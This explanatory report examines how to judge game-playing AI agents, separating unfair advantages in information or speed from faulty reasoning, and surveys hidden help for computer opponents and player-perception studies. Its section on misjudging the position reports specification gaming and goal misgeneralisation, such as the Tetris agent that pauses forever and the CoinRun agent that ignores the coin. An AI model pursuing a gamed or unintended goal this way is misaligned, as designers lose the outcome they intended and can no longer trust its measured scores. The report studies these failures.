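# Unfair advantage or faulty reasoning: how to judge AI agents that play games

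## Unfair advantage and faulty reasoning: the distinction and its terms

A game-playing agent is a program that observes a game, chooses actions and carries them out. Researchers have built such programs since the early days of artificial intelligence, at first for board games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in 2016. Interest then moved to video games that run in real time, above all StarCraft II and Dota 2. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) traces this history and the disputes that followed several of the famous wins over whether the program had met its human opponent on equal terms.

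Much of that dispute concerns the agent's interface, the channel through which it receives information from the game and sends commands back. A person plays through a screen, a mouse and a keyboard, but an agent may read a list of every unit's position and health from the game's software and send orders without moving a cursor. Such an agent can therefore win by seeing more or acting faster than any human could, and opponents often call this cheating even where no rule forbids it. An agent can also win by breaking the rules, and it may reason badly whether it wins or loses.

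### One cycle of play

StarCraft II stores every command in a replay file, which makes it well suited to studying what a player does from moment to moment. Each side gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's base, all in real time. Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013), in *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool*, collected replays from 3,360 players, from beginners to professionals, and divided the play into cycles in which the player moves the screen to part of the map, looks at what is there, gives a few orders and moves on. On average, players gave their first order about 720 milliseconds (ms) after arriving at a new view, and they gave about five orders per visit. Players in the lowest league took roughly five seconds per cycle, while professionals gave about as many orders in about half the time.

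An agent goes through the same cycle of observing, deciding and acting. When observing, it may receive privileged information, meaning facts about the game that a human in the same position could not see. Chess and Go have no such facts because they are games of perfect information, in which both players see the whole board and every move. StarCraft II is a game of imperfect information because it has fog of war, which hides the parts of the map that a player's own units cannot see.

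The screen imposes a separate limit. *Over the Hill at 24* (Thompson, Blair and Henrey, 2014) reports that a player's view covers less than 5% of a typical competitive StarCraft II map, with the rest shown only in a coarse miniature in the corner. An agent that sees through the fog has information that no human could get through skill. An early version of DeepMind's AlphaStar could not see through the fog, but it took in the whole visible map at once. A person could have gathered the same information piece by piece by moving the screen, so the agent's advantage was in time and attention.

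Reasoning failures occur at the decision stage. A reasoning failure is a bad choice that better information or faster execution would not have prevented. An agent that marches its army into a larger force hidden by the fog may have lost only because it lacked information. But if it had been watching the larger force for a minute and marched in anyway, with time to turn back, it misjudged the fight.

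One bad choice is weak evidence of a lasting fault. An exploit, which is a tactic that repeatedly beats an agent by using a fixed weakness in its play, is stronger evidence. An agent can win nearly all its games and still be open to an exploit. Canaan and colleagues report that when OpenAI let the public play its Dota 2 agent for four days in 2019, the agent won 99.4% of its competitive games, yet one human team beat it ten times in a row. Either that team was far stronger than the others or it had found a tactic that kept working.

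At the action stage, an agent may have superhuman execution, meaning that it acts faster, more precisely or in more places at once than a human can. Players usually describe speed in actions per minute (APM), which counts every command a player issues, useful or not. The average in the 2013 StarCraft II sample was 117. APM does not measure reaction delay, the time between an event in the game and the agent's first response to it. An agent with a modest APM can still respond to a sudden attack almost instantly.

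Matching an agent's APM to that of human experts does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Madan (2020), in *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans*, points out that people waste many of their actions while an agent need not, so an agent with the same APM distribution can still get more out of it. Madan adds that concerns of this kind do not apply to turn-based games such as chess and Go. A person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, and a robot arm would not have made it a better or fairer player.

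Rule-breaking means winning by a means that the rules or the organisers' instructions forbid. It enters the cycle when the agent does something other than a permitted move, such as altering the stored position of a chess game instead of moving a piece. It doesn't depend on the agent's speed or eyesight, and the plan behind it may be sound as a way of getting a win recorded.

Only rule-breaking is cheating in the strict sense. Whether an advantage in information or execution is *unfair* depends on what the game is supposed to test. Canaan and colleagues compare weightlifting, where nobody objects that the strongest lifter has an edge, with a version of chess that hands out pieces according to how much each player can lift. Fast hands are a legitimate part of human StarCraft II, so the objection to a fast agent has to be that its speed is so far outside the human range that the contest no longer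 tests much else. Canaan and colleagues, whose classification of fairness has seven dimensions, also notice a double standard in which spectators praise a human who calculates further ahead or stays calmer, but may call the same edge unfair in a machine.

### How fast people react

Calling an agent's speed superhuman requires a human figure for comparison, and that figure depends heavily on the task. In the simplest task, a person presses a button when something appears. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65, who clicked a gaming mouse as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on either side of a screen. The mean reaction time was 231 ms, or 213 ms after subtracting the monitor and mouse delays. The youngest group, aged 18 to 24, averaged 218 ms, or about 200 ms after the same correction. Other large computer-based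 studies had reported means from 233 ms to nearly 400 ms, and Woods and colleagues attributed part of that spread to slow equipment.

Regular players are quicker than other people. *Psychomotor Performance in Esports Players* (Szabo, Stoian and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 adults who played the team game League of Legends for at least 20 hours a week with 36 who played little or not at all. The regular players clicked about 45 ms sooner. The study doesn't show whether playing made them faster or whether faster people took up the game.

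People take longer to react when they have to choose between responses. *Age-related changes in motor planning for prior intentions* (2024) reports that young adults took an average of 365 ms to press whichever of two keys matched an arrow, and older adults took 414 ms. In a real game, players must also recognise what is on the screen and decide what to do about it, and the 720 ms that StarCraft II players took between a new view and a first order includes that time. But players also choose when to move the view, so this measure is only loosely comparable to laboratory reaction time.

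A common remedy for an agent's speed advantage is to build in a fixed delay. A delay of 200 ms matches the reaction time of a young adult who is waiting for a single signal and has a single possible answer, but it is too short to match a player who must notice a threat among dozens of moving units, pick a reply and aim it. Small differences also add up over a game. Thompson, Blair and Henrey estimated that a low-league player of 39 is about 150 ms slower per cycle than an otherwise equal player of 24, and so loses about 30 seconds over the 200 cycles of a 15-minute game. An agent that needed 220 ms per cycle where a person needs 720 ms would gain 100 seconds over the same game.

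### A worked example

Good execution can hide poor choices of plan. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose an agent must choose between two plans in every game and picks the better one in only 30% of games. How often each plan wins depends on how well the agent carries it out.

| | Win rate with the better plan | Win rate with the worse plan | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 80% | 20% | 38% |
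| Superhuman execution | 95% | 75% | 81% |

The overall win rates are weighted averages: 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.38 at human speed, and 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.81 with superhuman execution. Superhuman execution raises the agent's win rate without improving its decisions. If the agent kept human speed but always chose the better plan, it would win 80% of its games, slightly less than 81%.

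So one agent can have both an unfair advantage and a reasoning failure. They occur at different stages of the cycle, and removing either would leave the other in place. The advantage may even help the failure persist. Learning to pick the better plan every time would raise the win rate from 38% to 80% at human speed, a gain of 42 percentage points, but only from 81% to 95% with superhuman execution, a gain of 14 points. If designers judge an agent by its wins, or train it on them, they have much less reason to correct its judgement when it is fast.

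The example also shows why the cause cannot be inferred from a final score alone. Let *p* be the share of games in which an agent picks the better plan. Its win rate is then 0.20 + 0.60*p* at human speed and 0.75 + 0.20*p* with superhuman execution. Suppose we know only that an agent wins 78% of its games. It could be an excellent planner playing at human speed, with *p* at about 97%, or a very poor planner with superhuman execution, with *p* at 15%.

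Single games are no easier to interpret, even for someone who knows that the agent is fast. With the worse plan, the fast agent wins 75 out of 100 games. Assuming that speed never makes it lose a game it would otherwise have won, it would have won about 20 of those at human speed and needed its extra speed for the other 55 or so. The score of a single win doesn't show whether the agent needed that speed.

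This problem is an instance of a general distinction that cognitive scientists draw between performance, what a system does on a task, and competence, what it is capable of under ideal conditions. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) illustrates the distinction with a student who passes an exam by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from nerves. People tend to forget the second case when they judge machines. An agent may lose because a clumsy interface stopped it from carrying out a good plan, and then the loss is weak evidence about its judgement.

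In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) proposes dealing with such mismatches by putting human-like limits on the machine, putting machine-like limits on the human, or fitting the task to each of them. For game agents, the usual choice is to limit the machine. Such a handicap test removes an agent's advantage in information or execution and measures how much of its performance remains. In the invented example, the test would slow the agent down, and its win rate would fall from 81% to 38%.

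### Misjudging the position and pursuing the wrong thing

So far, "reasoning badly" has meant choosing a poor route to victory. People also say a system has gone wrong when it skilfully pursues something its designers did not want. These two failures are easy to confuse because both end in a low score on the designers' measure.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) separated failures of capability from failures of goal in a platform game, CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. The researchers then moved it to random places. An agent that dies or gets stuck on the way has failed in capability, but the trained agent usually dodged the hazards competently, ignored the coin and ran to the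 end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had worked as well as going for the coin throughout training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

In a second game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent still collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless.

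The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model misaligned when its goals conflict with its developers' intentions. It uses the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like the coin, where a model learns the wrong general lesson from its training, and goal misspecification for cases where the goal people gave the model did not properly capture what they meant. Old video games provide good examples of misspecification. Madan describes an agent that earned points for placing blocks in Tetris, which stacked them haphazardly and then paused the game just before it would have lost. Another agent, playing the arcade game Q*bert, found a bug that let it score nearly a million points without reaching the second level. A human player later reproduced the Q*bert trick on a real console, so it did not depend on superhuman execution.

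None of these agents necessarily broke a rule. Tetris allows pausing, and nothing forbade running past the coin. An agent that pursues an unwanted goal breaks the rules only if it does so by forbidden means. Pursuing such a goal is also not a reasoning failure, as this report uses the term, because the agent may have judged the position well for the goal it had acquired.

The remedies differ too. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans ahead with an internal model of its environment. A more accurate model should help the agent make fewer mistakes. But if its measure of success is skewed, a more accurate model can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

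This distinction can be hard to make in practice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that in real settings an agent with a wrong goal often behaves incompetently too, and an observer can judge only from the behaviour. Even in CoinRun, the agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level rather than simply moving right, and Langosco and colleagues favoured "move right" only after further experiments.

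Consistency is a limited test of whether a game agent's error comes from a wrong goal or from muddled reasoning. A wrong goal should produce the same error every time, but a plain misjudgement can recur just as reliably. An exploit works only because the agent repeats its misjudgement. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this consistency in language models. It gave a model the same exam questions and coding tasks many times and split its error into bias, the part that recurs, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of variance became.

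## Commercial games: hidden help for computer opponents and deliberate mistakes

Researchers usually build game-playing agents to win. Game companies need opponents that customers enjoy playing against, and customers rarely enjoy playing against the strongest possible opponent. In *What is Game AI?*, Dill (2013) distinguishes academic AI, which tries to maximise its chances of success, from game AI, which tries to give the player a particular experience. Game AI needs only an *illusion of intelligence*, which works whenever the player responds to the opponent as if it were real, even if the underlying program is very simple.

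Designers keep up the illusion by secretly helping weak opponents and making strong ones play worse than they could. Developers and players call an opponent that gets secret help a *cheating AI*. The term is looser than rule-breaking, since the designers who give the help also write the rules. It also has no agreed boundary. Dill asks whether a strategy-game opponent that buys units at a discount is cheating, and whether the answer changes if the player picks the size of the discount and the game calls it a difficulty level.

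### Discounts and free Wonders in Civilization

In the Civilization strategy games, each player leads a people through history, founding cities, developing technologies and competing to build Wonders, monuments that only one player can complete. Soren Johnson, the lead designer and AI programmer of Civilization IV, described the series' hidden help for computer opponents in *GD Column 7* (2009), a column for Game Developer magazine. The games are turn-based, so computer opponents gain nothing from being faster than a person. Instead, they get discounts on units, buildings and technologies. The discounts grow with the difficulty level, and at the lowest levels the computer opponents get a penalty.

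Suppose a Wonder requires 400 points of production and a city produces 10 points a turn. A human needs 40 turns to build it. With a 20% discount, the computer needs 320 points, or 32 turns. It can waste a fifth of its production on bad decisions and still finish at the same time as the human, even without extra information or faster reactions. A discount can therefore make up for faulty judgement, just as superhuman execution can.

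According to Johnson, players rarely resented the discounts because the effect on any one turn was too small to notice, and those who looked into the details usually understood why the computer needed help. Other kinds of help made them angry. In the first Civilization, the computer could create free units under the fog of war, and it occasionally received an instant Wonder that a player had often spent many turns working on. Players accepted losing a Wonder to an opponent with a steady discount, but not to one that got it for free.

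Players also complained about strategies that a human might well have used. In the first Civilization game, the computer civilizations declared war on the human if the human was leading by 1900. Most players would have done the same to a leading rival in a multiplayer game, but they felt the computer was ganging up on them. For Civilization III, the designers made the computer ignore whether a rival was human when it conducted diplomacy.

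Players remained suspicious even so. Experienced players had learned to sell technology to a poor neighbour for whatever gold it had, and the designers taught the computer civilizations to do the same. The computer civilizations then traded so freely that they all stayed at about the same level of technology, which looked to players like a cartel. In Civilization IV the designers deliberately crippled the computer civilizations' ability to trade with one another.

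An accusation of cheating is therefore weak evidence that a program had an unfair advantage. In this case, the accusation led the designers to weaken a sensible and legal strategy, because Johnson judged the opponent by how the game felt to the player. In a 2008 talk, later posted on the website Designer Notes as *Playing to Lose*, Johnson described the same conflict as one between "good" AI and "fun" AI, and placed Civilization somewhere between the two.

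### Sight through the fog of war

A strategy game's software stores the position of every unit, so a computer opponent can see through the fog of war unless a programmer prevents it. According to *The complete cheat guide*, a list compiled by players of Civilization III, the computer knows the whole map before exploring it. It also knows where every unit is, and therefore which cities have no defenders. The guide lists a telltale sign of this hidden knowledge, which is that the computer tries to settle land where a valuable resource will appear only later. The compiler wanted someone from Firaxis, the game's developer, to act as final judge, so the list records what players had worked out from outside the company.

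Designers have a practical reason for giving this help. As Dill explains, it is fairly easy to limit a computer opponent to what is in its line of sight, but much harder to make it remember what it saw and guess what happened next. If an army disappears behind a hill and a similar one appears elsewhere, the program has to decide whether it is the same army. People are fairly good at this, and when they guess wrong and lose, they tend to blame bad luck and start another game. But they win easily if the computer guesses wrong, and decide that it is stupid.

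Dill worked on Kohan 2, a real-time strategy game with two hidden cheats of this kind. About every 30 seconds, the computer had a random chance to use hidden information to explore an area with something good in it. It also received the approximate strength of enemy forces in each area, which let it send forces of a sensible size, but it did not receive the positions of individual units. None of the reviewers noticed the cheats, and much of the intelligent behaviour they praised was a side effect of them. They mistook privileged information for good judgement, the opposite of the mistake Civilization's players made about trading.

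The fog can also hide armies that the computer did not have to pay for or recruit. Dill describes how the original Warcraft, another real-time strategy game, waited a fixed time and then created attackers just beyond the player's sight. It kept adding more until the player's defences had nearly collapsed, then stopped and let the player win. This gave players of any ability a desperate battle, but only as long as they did not know how it worked.

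### Racing cars on a rubber band

In a racing game, a player who is much better or worse than the computer's drivers soon ends up alone on the track. The usual remedy is *rubber-banding*, in which the program tracks each computer-controlled car's distance from the player, slows down the cars in front and speeds up those behind. Jimenez, who helped develop the AI for the off-road racing game Pure at Black Rock Studio, accepts that this keeps other cars near the player for the whole race. But players easily spot cars that go impossibly fast or absurdly slowly. The first three-quarters of the race also hardly count, because a player who has driven well can lose through a single mistake near the end, and one who has driven badly can still win.

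Another giveaway, according to contributors to the fan-run wiki TV Tropes, is that a player can finish the same track twice in about the same time but come first once and sixth the next. In their university lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Computer Games*, Laird and Jamin warn that a player who realises what is happening can exploit the system by driving slowly until the end of the race, which makes the opponents slow down too.

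Black Rock replaced rubber-banding with what it called a race script. Each computer rider in Pure has skills, such as performing tricks, rated from 0 to 1. The program gives the rider a target point ahead of or behind the player, and raises or lowers the rider's skills to bring it closer to that point. The correction grows with the distance from the target, up to a limit of, say, 150 metres.

The targets move during the race. The leading group's target starts 500 metres ahead of the player and ends level with the player. The middle group's target moves from 250 metres ahead to 250 metres behind, so the player seems to catch and pass the group through steady good driving. A few riders always aim to stay beside the player. Over the last fifth of the race, the program gradually stops riders from improving on their initial skills, which makes it harder for them to recover from mistakes and gives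 the player some room for error.

Jimenez presents the race script as an alternative to rubber-banding, but it also adjusts the opponents to the player, more gradually and within limits set by the difficulty level. At a conference covered by MCV, the studio's lead gameplay programmer, Iain Gilfeather, argued that players want to feel that their opponents follow the same rules. The race script preserves that feeling, even though the opponents still follow different rules.

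Being open about the help can work better than hiding it. In Mario Kart, drivers collect random items from boxes on the track, and those at the back get more powerful items than the leader. Johnson argues that players accept this because they can see how it works and know they will benefit if they fall behind.

### Perfect aim and reading the player's buttons

In shooting games, computer-controlled enemies have superhuman aim by default. The game stores the player's exact position, and Shamus Young's *AI Follies*, an article about programming these enemies, explains that they will hit the player every time unless the programmer makes them miss. Players notice when they take heavy damage from an enemy they have barely seen.

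A fighting game can give its computer opponent even more help by passing it the player's button press before drawing the punch. This is an easy way to create a difficult opponent, because the program doesn't have to predict what the player will do next.

Suppose a game draws 60 frames a second and a punch takes 10 frames to land. The defender has 167 ms, which is shorter than even a young adult's simple reaction time. A person can block that punch only by anticipating it, but a program can block it every time, either by reading the player's button press or by reacting immediately to the first frame of the punch. The player sees an opponent that always blocks and cannot easily tell whether the cause is privileged information or superhuman execution. Only a block that began before the punch was visible would show that the program had read the button press.

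An article on Tuts+, a programming tutorial site, argues that people who practice against opponents with perfect reflexes or vision in all directions learn to look for an exploit rather than to play the game well.

### Delayed reactions and missed shots

Developers use the phrase *artificial stupidity* in two nearly opposite senses. Dill uses it for accidental blunders, such as walking into a wall or ignoring a player who is shooting, and says developers must always avoid them. In an article for game programmers about intentional mistakes, Lars Lidén uses it for weaknesses that designers add on purpose.

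Laird and Jamin pass on Lidén's list of eleven ways for computer opponents to be stupid. Much of the advice is meant to give the player time. When an enemy first sees the player, it should run for cover or look for a good position before shooting, and its first shot should miss. An enemy should make a noise or shout before attacking from behind. When many enemies surround the player, only a couple should attack while the others look busy reloading or moving about. These delays are for the player's enjoyment, so designers don't need to match them to measured human reaction times.

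Bad aim has a similar purpose, because bullets flying past keep the player moving and tense without ending the game. Half-Life, a shooter from 1998, spread its enemies' shots over as much as 40 degrees. *AI in First-Person Shooter Games*, another set of slides that draws on Lidén, explains how to miss convincingly. The program first calculates the chance of a hit from factors such as the enemy's skill, the range and the target's speed. It then uses a random number to decide whether the shot should hit. If not, the enemy aims at a point outside the player's body but within the player's field of view.

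Designers can overdo deliberate mistakes. A developer of the driving game Wheelman, writing in Game Developer, warns that enemies look stupid if the player can stand in the open and pick them off one by one. Lidén similarly distinguishes planned weaknesses, such as stopping to prepare a weapon before an attack, which make a character more believable, from unintended mistakes, which remind the player that it is a program. But designers can make some unintended mistakes seem human, for example by having an enemy look horrified or shout when its grenade bounces off a wall and lands at its feet.

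### An opponent that was "too good" at random

Players can also see skill where a program has none. West (2009), in *Intelligent Mistakes*, recalls writing the computer opponent for Steve Davis World Snooker about twenty years earlier. The program potted the most valuable ball it could. On the easy level, West added a random error to the angle of each shot. The client complained that the opponent was too good, and complained again after West made the expert level less accurate.

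When the client's staff visited the office, it turned out they meant the easy level. They were happy that the computer missed many shots but thought its positional play was too clever. After each shot, the white ball seemed to stop somewhere convenient for the computer's next shot or awkward for the human.

The program never calculated where the white ball would go, and quite often the ball went into a pocket. West's explanation is that people assume a computer thinks as they would. A person who pots ball after ball must be planning where the white will stop, but the program could pot from almost anywhere, so it had little need to plan. The client faulted the opponent for playing too well, even though it did not have the positional skill it appeared to have.

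West's remedy was to make the program cleverer. To give the player a chance, a snooker program should work out where the white ball will stop, so that it can miss its own pot and leave the player an attractive shot.

### Choosing a worse move

Chess programs allow the most exact control over mistakes, because they give each possible move a score, usually measured in pawns, and play the highest-scoring move. The simplest way to weaken such a program is to limit how much it calculates, but West objects that it then makes mistakes no person would make. Rollason describes this difficulty in *Playing Badly Well*, based on work with Treebeard, the program behind a popular chess app. A conventional program that looks only one move ahead, and then checks the captures that could follow, still beats average players. If the programmer removes the check on captures, the program will give up piece after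 piece to delay the inevitable loss of its queen.

Another method is to add random numbers to the scores. Suppose a program is choosing between two moves whose scores differ by *d* pawns. It adds a separate random number between 0 and *r* to each score and plays the move with the higher total. It picks the worse move with probability (*r* − *d*)² / (2*r*²) if *d* is smaller than *r*, and never otherwise.

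| Difference between the moves | Worse move chosen with *r* = 0.75 | Worse move chosen with *r* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 pawns | 38% | 45% |
| 0.5 pawns | 6% | 26% |
| 1 pawn | 0% | 10% |

With random numbers of up to three-quarters of a pawn, the program never gives away a whole pawn, but it gets more than a third of its choices between nearly equal moves wrong. To make it lose a pawn one time in ten, the designer has to raise the limit to about 1.8 pawns, which makes those close choices almost random. Such an opponent plays aimlessly and only occasionally makes a blunder that a beginner could punish.

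A more convincing opponent would score everything correctly except for one threat it misses. If it missed an attack on a pawn one time in ten, it would lose the pawn as often as the noisy program does but still play well in quiet positions.

In outline, Treebeard estimates how likely a person is to miss each attack. The estimate is higher for attacks from far across the board and for those further ahead in the game, and lower for attacks on a king or queen. If the estimate is high enough, the program leaves that capture out of its calculations.

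Rollason tried the method on a known opening trap in which Black gives up a knight and a bishop to win White's queen. At a very low playing level, the program found the trap at once without the modelled errors. With them, it searched as deeply and examined as many positions but missed the coming attack on the queen. To produce the same oversight with random numbers alone, Rollason needed values of up to three-quarters of a pawn, which would have ruined the rest of the program's play.

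In head-to-head tests at equal search depth, the program with modelled errors won between 15% and 40% of its games, depending on the setting. Rollason admits having no formal way to check that the errors are human-like and relies on the app's popularity as evidence, though that could have other causes. The lowest levels still use a lot of randomness because complete beginners want an opponent they can beat.

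West followed the same steps in a poker game. The computer players made the same full calculation at every difficulty level, including tens of thousands of simulated hands, and the weaker ones then departed from the best play. A weaker one might fold a hand worth playing when the human bet heavily, as a timid person would.

West also describes a mode of the chess program Fritz that looks for positions in which the human can win a piece or gain some other advantage. Once the human has taken the chance, Fritz plays to win. Fritz has to play better chess than its opponent to create these chances, so its defeats in this mode are very weak evidence of what it can do.

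### The case for hidden help and the case against it

The main argument for hidden help is that it provides a challenge with little development work. Developers have little time, and giving the computer opponent in Kohan 2 a rough figure for enemy strength meant they didn't have to solve the hard problem of estimating armies it could not see. Help can also extend a game's life for players who have become too good for the computer's best play without it. Dill advises developers to cheat if and only if it improves the player's experience, and warns that getting caught changes that experience, usually for the worse.

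Players who know that a game could cheat may stop trusting it even when it doesn't. In Puzzle Quest, the player and the computer take turns lining up coloured pieces, and new pieces fall in from out of sight. About 2% of the time, three new pieces of one colour land together and score by luck. Many players were convinced that the game rigged these drops for the computer, even though the developers repeatedly denied it. Johnson suggests that the developers should have cheated in the player's favour by giving only the human lucky drops, then openly given the computer stronger equipment to restore the balance.

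Hidden help also makes defeat less instructive. A player who loses a Wonder to better planning can copy the plan next time. If the game instantly gave the Wonder to the computer opponent, there is no plan to copy, and the player may draw the wrong lesson by looking for a mistake they didn't make.

The developers of Galactic Civilizations II, a space strategy game, dealt with both problems by telling players how the computer plays at different difficulty levels. In a forum post, one of them, Draginol, listed eight levels. At the sixth, "Intelligent", the computer uses its best methods and plays the same game as the human, with no bonuses or penalties. At the eighth, "Incredible", it gets very large bonuses and, by design, very lucky guesses. A player who loses at "Intelligent" knows that the computer played better. But to offer such a level, a developer has to build an opponent that plays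 well without help, which hidden help was meant to make unnecessary.

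## Why players take superhuman play for cheating: experiments with human players

A player who chooses the "Incredible" level in Galactic Civilizations II knows that the computer gets help. Someone losing to a stranger online has to work out why from the stranger's behaviour. Opponents of DeepMind's AlphaStar were in this position when it played anonymously online.

Players have learned from human cheaters what to look for. An *aimbot* is a program that points the cheater's gun at an enemy, and a *map hack* removes the fog of war. People who use them react instantly, rarely miss and turn up exactly where a hidden opponent is. An agent with superhuman execution also reacts instantly and rarely misses, and an honest player who has scouted or guessed well also turns up in the right place.

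Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 opponents use an aimbot, that 18 of those 20 make an impossibly quick shot during a match, and that 1% of the 980 honest players seem to make one by luck. A player who sees such a shot is facing one of the 18 cheaters or one of about 10 honest players, so the chance that the opponent is cheating is about 65%. If 50 of the honest players are replaced by agents that the game's operator has approved and that always shoot this fast, the chance falls to about 23%. But players who don't know about the agents have no reason to revise their estimate, so they will go on accusing fast opponents of cheating.

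An opponent also can't easily check whether a program is cheating. In *Creating Human-like Synthetic Characters with Multiple Skill Levels* (2001), Laird and Duchi point out that people playing against a program are too busy to study it. They see only what it does in front of them and have to guess what information it has. Laird and Duchi therefore asked judges to watch recordings made from the program's point of view.

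### Speed, aim and looking human

The program played the shooting game Quake II. Laird and Duchi made 11 versions of it, changing one setting at a time. Each version fought the same expert for three minutes, as did five people with varying experience. Eight judges then watched recordings of the fights, without knowing which showed people, and rated the skill and human-likeness of the play from 1 to 10. Three judges saw each recording.

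| Time per decision | Program's kills per kill by the expert | Skill rating | Human-likeness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.25 seconds | 0.23 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.63 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.05 seconds | 0.71 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| About 0.025 seconds | 0.93 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The fastest version fought best, but the version that took a tenth of a second per decision looked more human and slightly more skilful to the judges. Slowing the program further did not help, because it began to crash into walls. The program often made several decisions in response to one event, so the time per decision is not its reaction delay.

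The version with the best aim also seemed less human. It used exact distances and speeds to shoot at where a moving enemy would be when the shot arrived, and it scored 5.0 for human-likeness, against 6.7 for versions with ordinary or poor aim. The five human players scored between 6.8 and 8.3. Laird and Duchi call this a pilot study, and with three judges per recording, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

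Morita and Hosobe, in *Video Game Agents with Human-like Behavior using the Deep Q-Network* (2023), added human weaknesses to an agent that had learned to play a version of Super Mario. They blurred what it saw with random noise, delayed its view of the game by four frames, and penalised it during training for changing buttons, to imitate tired fingers. They then added "confusion", which increased the noise and the delay whenever many objects surrounded Mario.

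Ten people watched clips of about 20 seconds and rated them from 1 to 7. The agent scored 1.7 for human-likeness without these limits, 3.3 with noise, delay and tiredness, and 4.3 when confusion was added. Its skill rating fell from 5.9 to 4.7, but viewers still rated it as more skilled than a human player, who scored 3.8 for skill and 5.4 for human-likeness.

Adding weaknesses did not always make an agent seem more human. When Morita and Hosobe added confusion to a weaker agent, trained by a simpler method, its human-likeness fell from 4.0 to 3.6. Viewers' comments suggest that speed was only part of what made the agents seem artificial. One complaint about the best version was that it rarely stopped, while a viewer of the human player liked that Mario seemed to pause and think about the next move.

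The two experiments show which behaviour looks mechanical. They don't show that players take mechanical behaviour for cheating, because viewers weren't asked whether anyone was cheating.

### The BotPrize contest of 2012

The BotPrize contest had people judge whether their opponents were human while playing against them. *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) proposed the contest as a version of the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Players fought in the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004 and used an extra "judging gun" to tag each opponent as human or bot. The grand prize was for a bot that people tagged as human more than half the time. Nobody won it from 2008 to 2011.

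Two bots shared the BotPrize in 2012. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen's *BotPrize 2012 Champion* gives scores of 52.2% for MirrorBot and 51.9% for their own bot, UT^2. The next best entry scored 36.0%, and the worst 16.0%. Human players averaged only 40%, according to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* (2012).

UT^2's designers made it imperfect on purpose. They evolved its fighting style by repeatedly selecting and varying small neural networks, keeping those that dealt more damage, took less and bumped into fewer walls. Schrum told UT Austin News that a bot selected only for eliminating enemies would develop perfect aim. The designers therefore made its shots less accurate when it moved fast or fired from far away, and the networks had to fight well within those limits. The bot also chased particular opponents when it would have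 done better to leave them, as people with a grudge do, and replayed recorded human movements to explore or free itself when stuck.

MirrorBot used imitation more directly. Its programmer, Mihai Polceanu, argues in *MirrorBot* that copying the behaviour of other players made it seem human.

Discover's *In Artificial Intelligence Competition, Two Bots Pass for Human* (2012) credited the victory to the bots' mistakes. This explanation is plausible given what Laird and Duchi found about aim, but the contest did not test it, because no version of UT^2 with perfect aim took part. The replayed movements or the grudges may have mattered as much.

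UT^2's score works out at 14 human tags from 27 judgments, and MirrorBot's at 12 from 23. One tag fewer would have put either bot below half. With so few judgments, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points in each direction, which is too wide to show that the bots seemed more human than the people did. The gap between the two winners and the weakest entries is more convincing.

The low human score means that judges took people for bots 60% of the time, but most of the players they faced were bots. GamesBeat's *How Unreal Tournament bots passed the Turing test* describes a final round with four humans, four of the game's built-in bots and the six entrants. Each human faced 13 others, ten of them bots. A judge who knew those numbers and guessed at random in that proportion would have tagged a human as a bot 77% of the time. Players in an ordinary online match usually expect human opponents,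 so they probably make this mistake less often.

### Telling players that the agent is superhuman

If players accuse an agent because they don't know why it is so fast, telling them why should help. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, tested this with 32 people who played StarCraft II against a professional-level agent whose actions per minute the researchers could vary. The players ranged from newcomers to people in the top 10% of their region in similar games. Some faced a human-level opponent, some faced a superhuman agent without being told what it was, and some faced a superhuman agent after being told.

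Afterwards the players rated their opponent from 1 to 5 on fairness, trust and toxicity. Fairness meant keeping to the game's normal limits and customs, including not using information a human could not have. Trust meant wanting another match or being willing to learn from the agent's play. Toxicity meant how hostile or demeaning the opponent seemed.

Chua and colleagues separately ran the experiment on players simulated by Google's language model Gemini. They asked the model to answer as a particular character, such as a beginner who overreacts to recent losses. In one sample prompt, the simulated player has just lost much of an army and received a message from the opponent giving a 90% probability of defeat.

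| Average rating of the superhuman agent | People, not told | People, told | Simulated, not told | Simulated, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, novices | 3.50 | 2.20 | 1.85 | 3.65 |
| Fairness, intermediates | 4.25 | 2.67 | – | – |
| Fairness, experts | 3.75 | 3.00 | 1.55 | 3.45 |
| Trust, novices | 3.50 | 4.80 | 2.45 | 4.50 |
| Trust, intermediates | 3.75 | 3.00 | – | – |
| Trust, experts | 3.25 | 4.60 | 1.70 | 4.35 |

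The table leaves out the simulated intermediates because the paper gives conflicting figures for them. The simulated novices and experts rated the agent much fairer once they knew it was superhuman, but people at all three levels rated it less fair. Chua and colleagues still say the human fairness ratings show "the same pattern" as the simulated ones.

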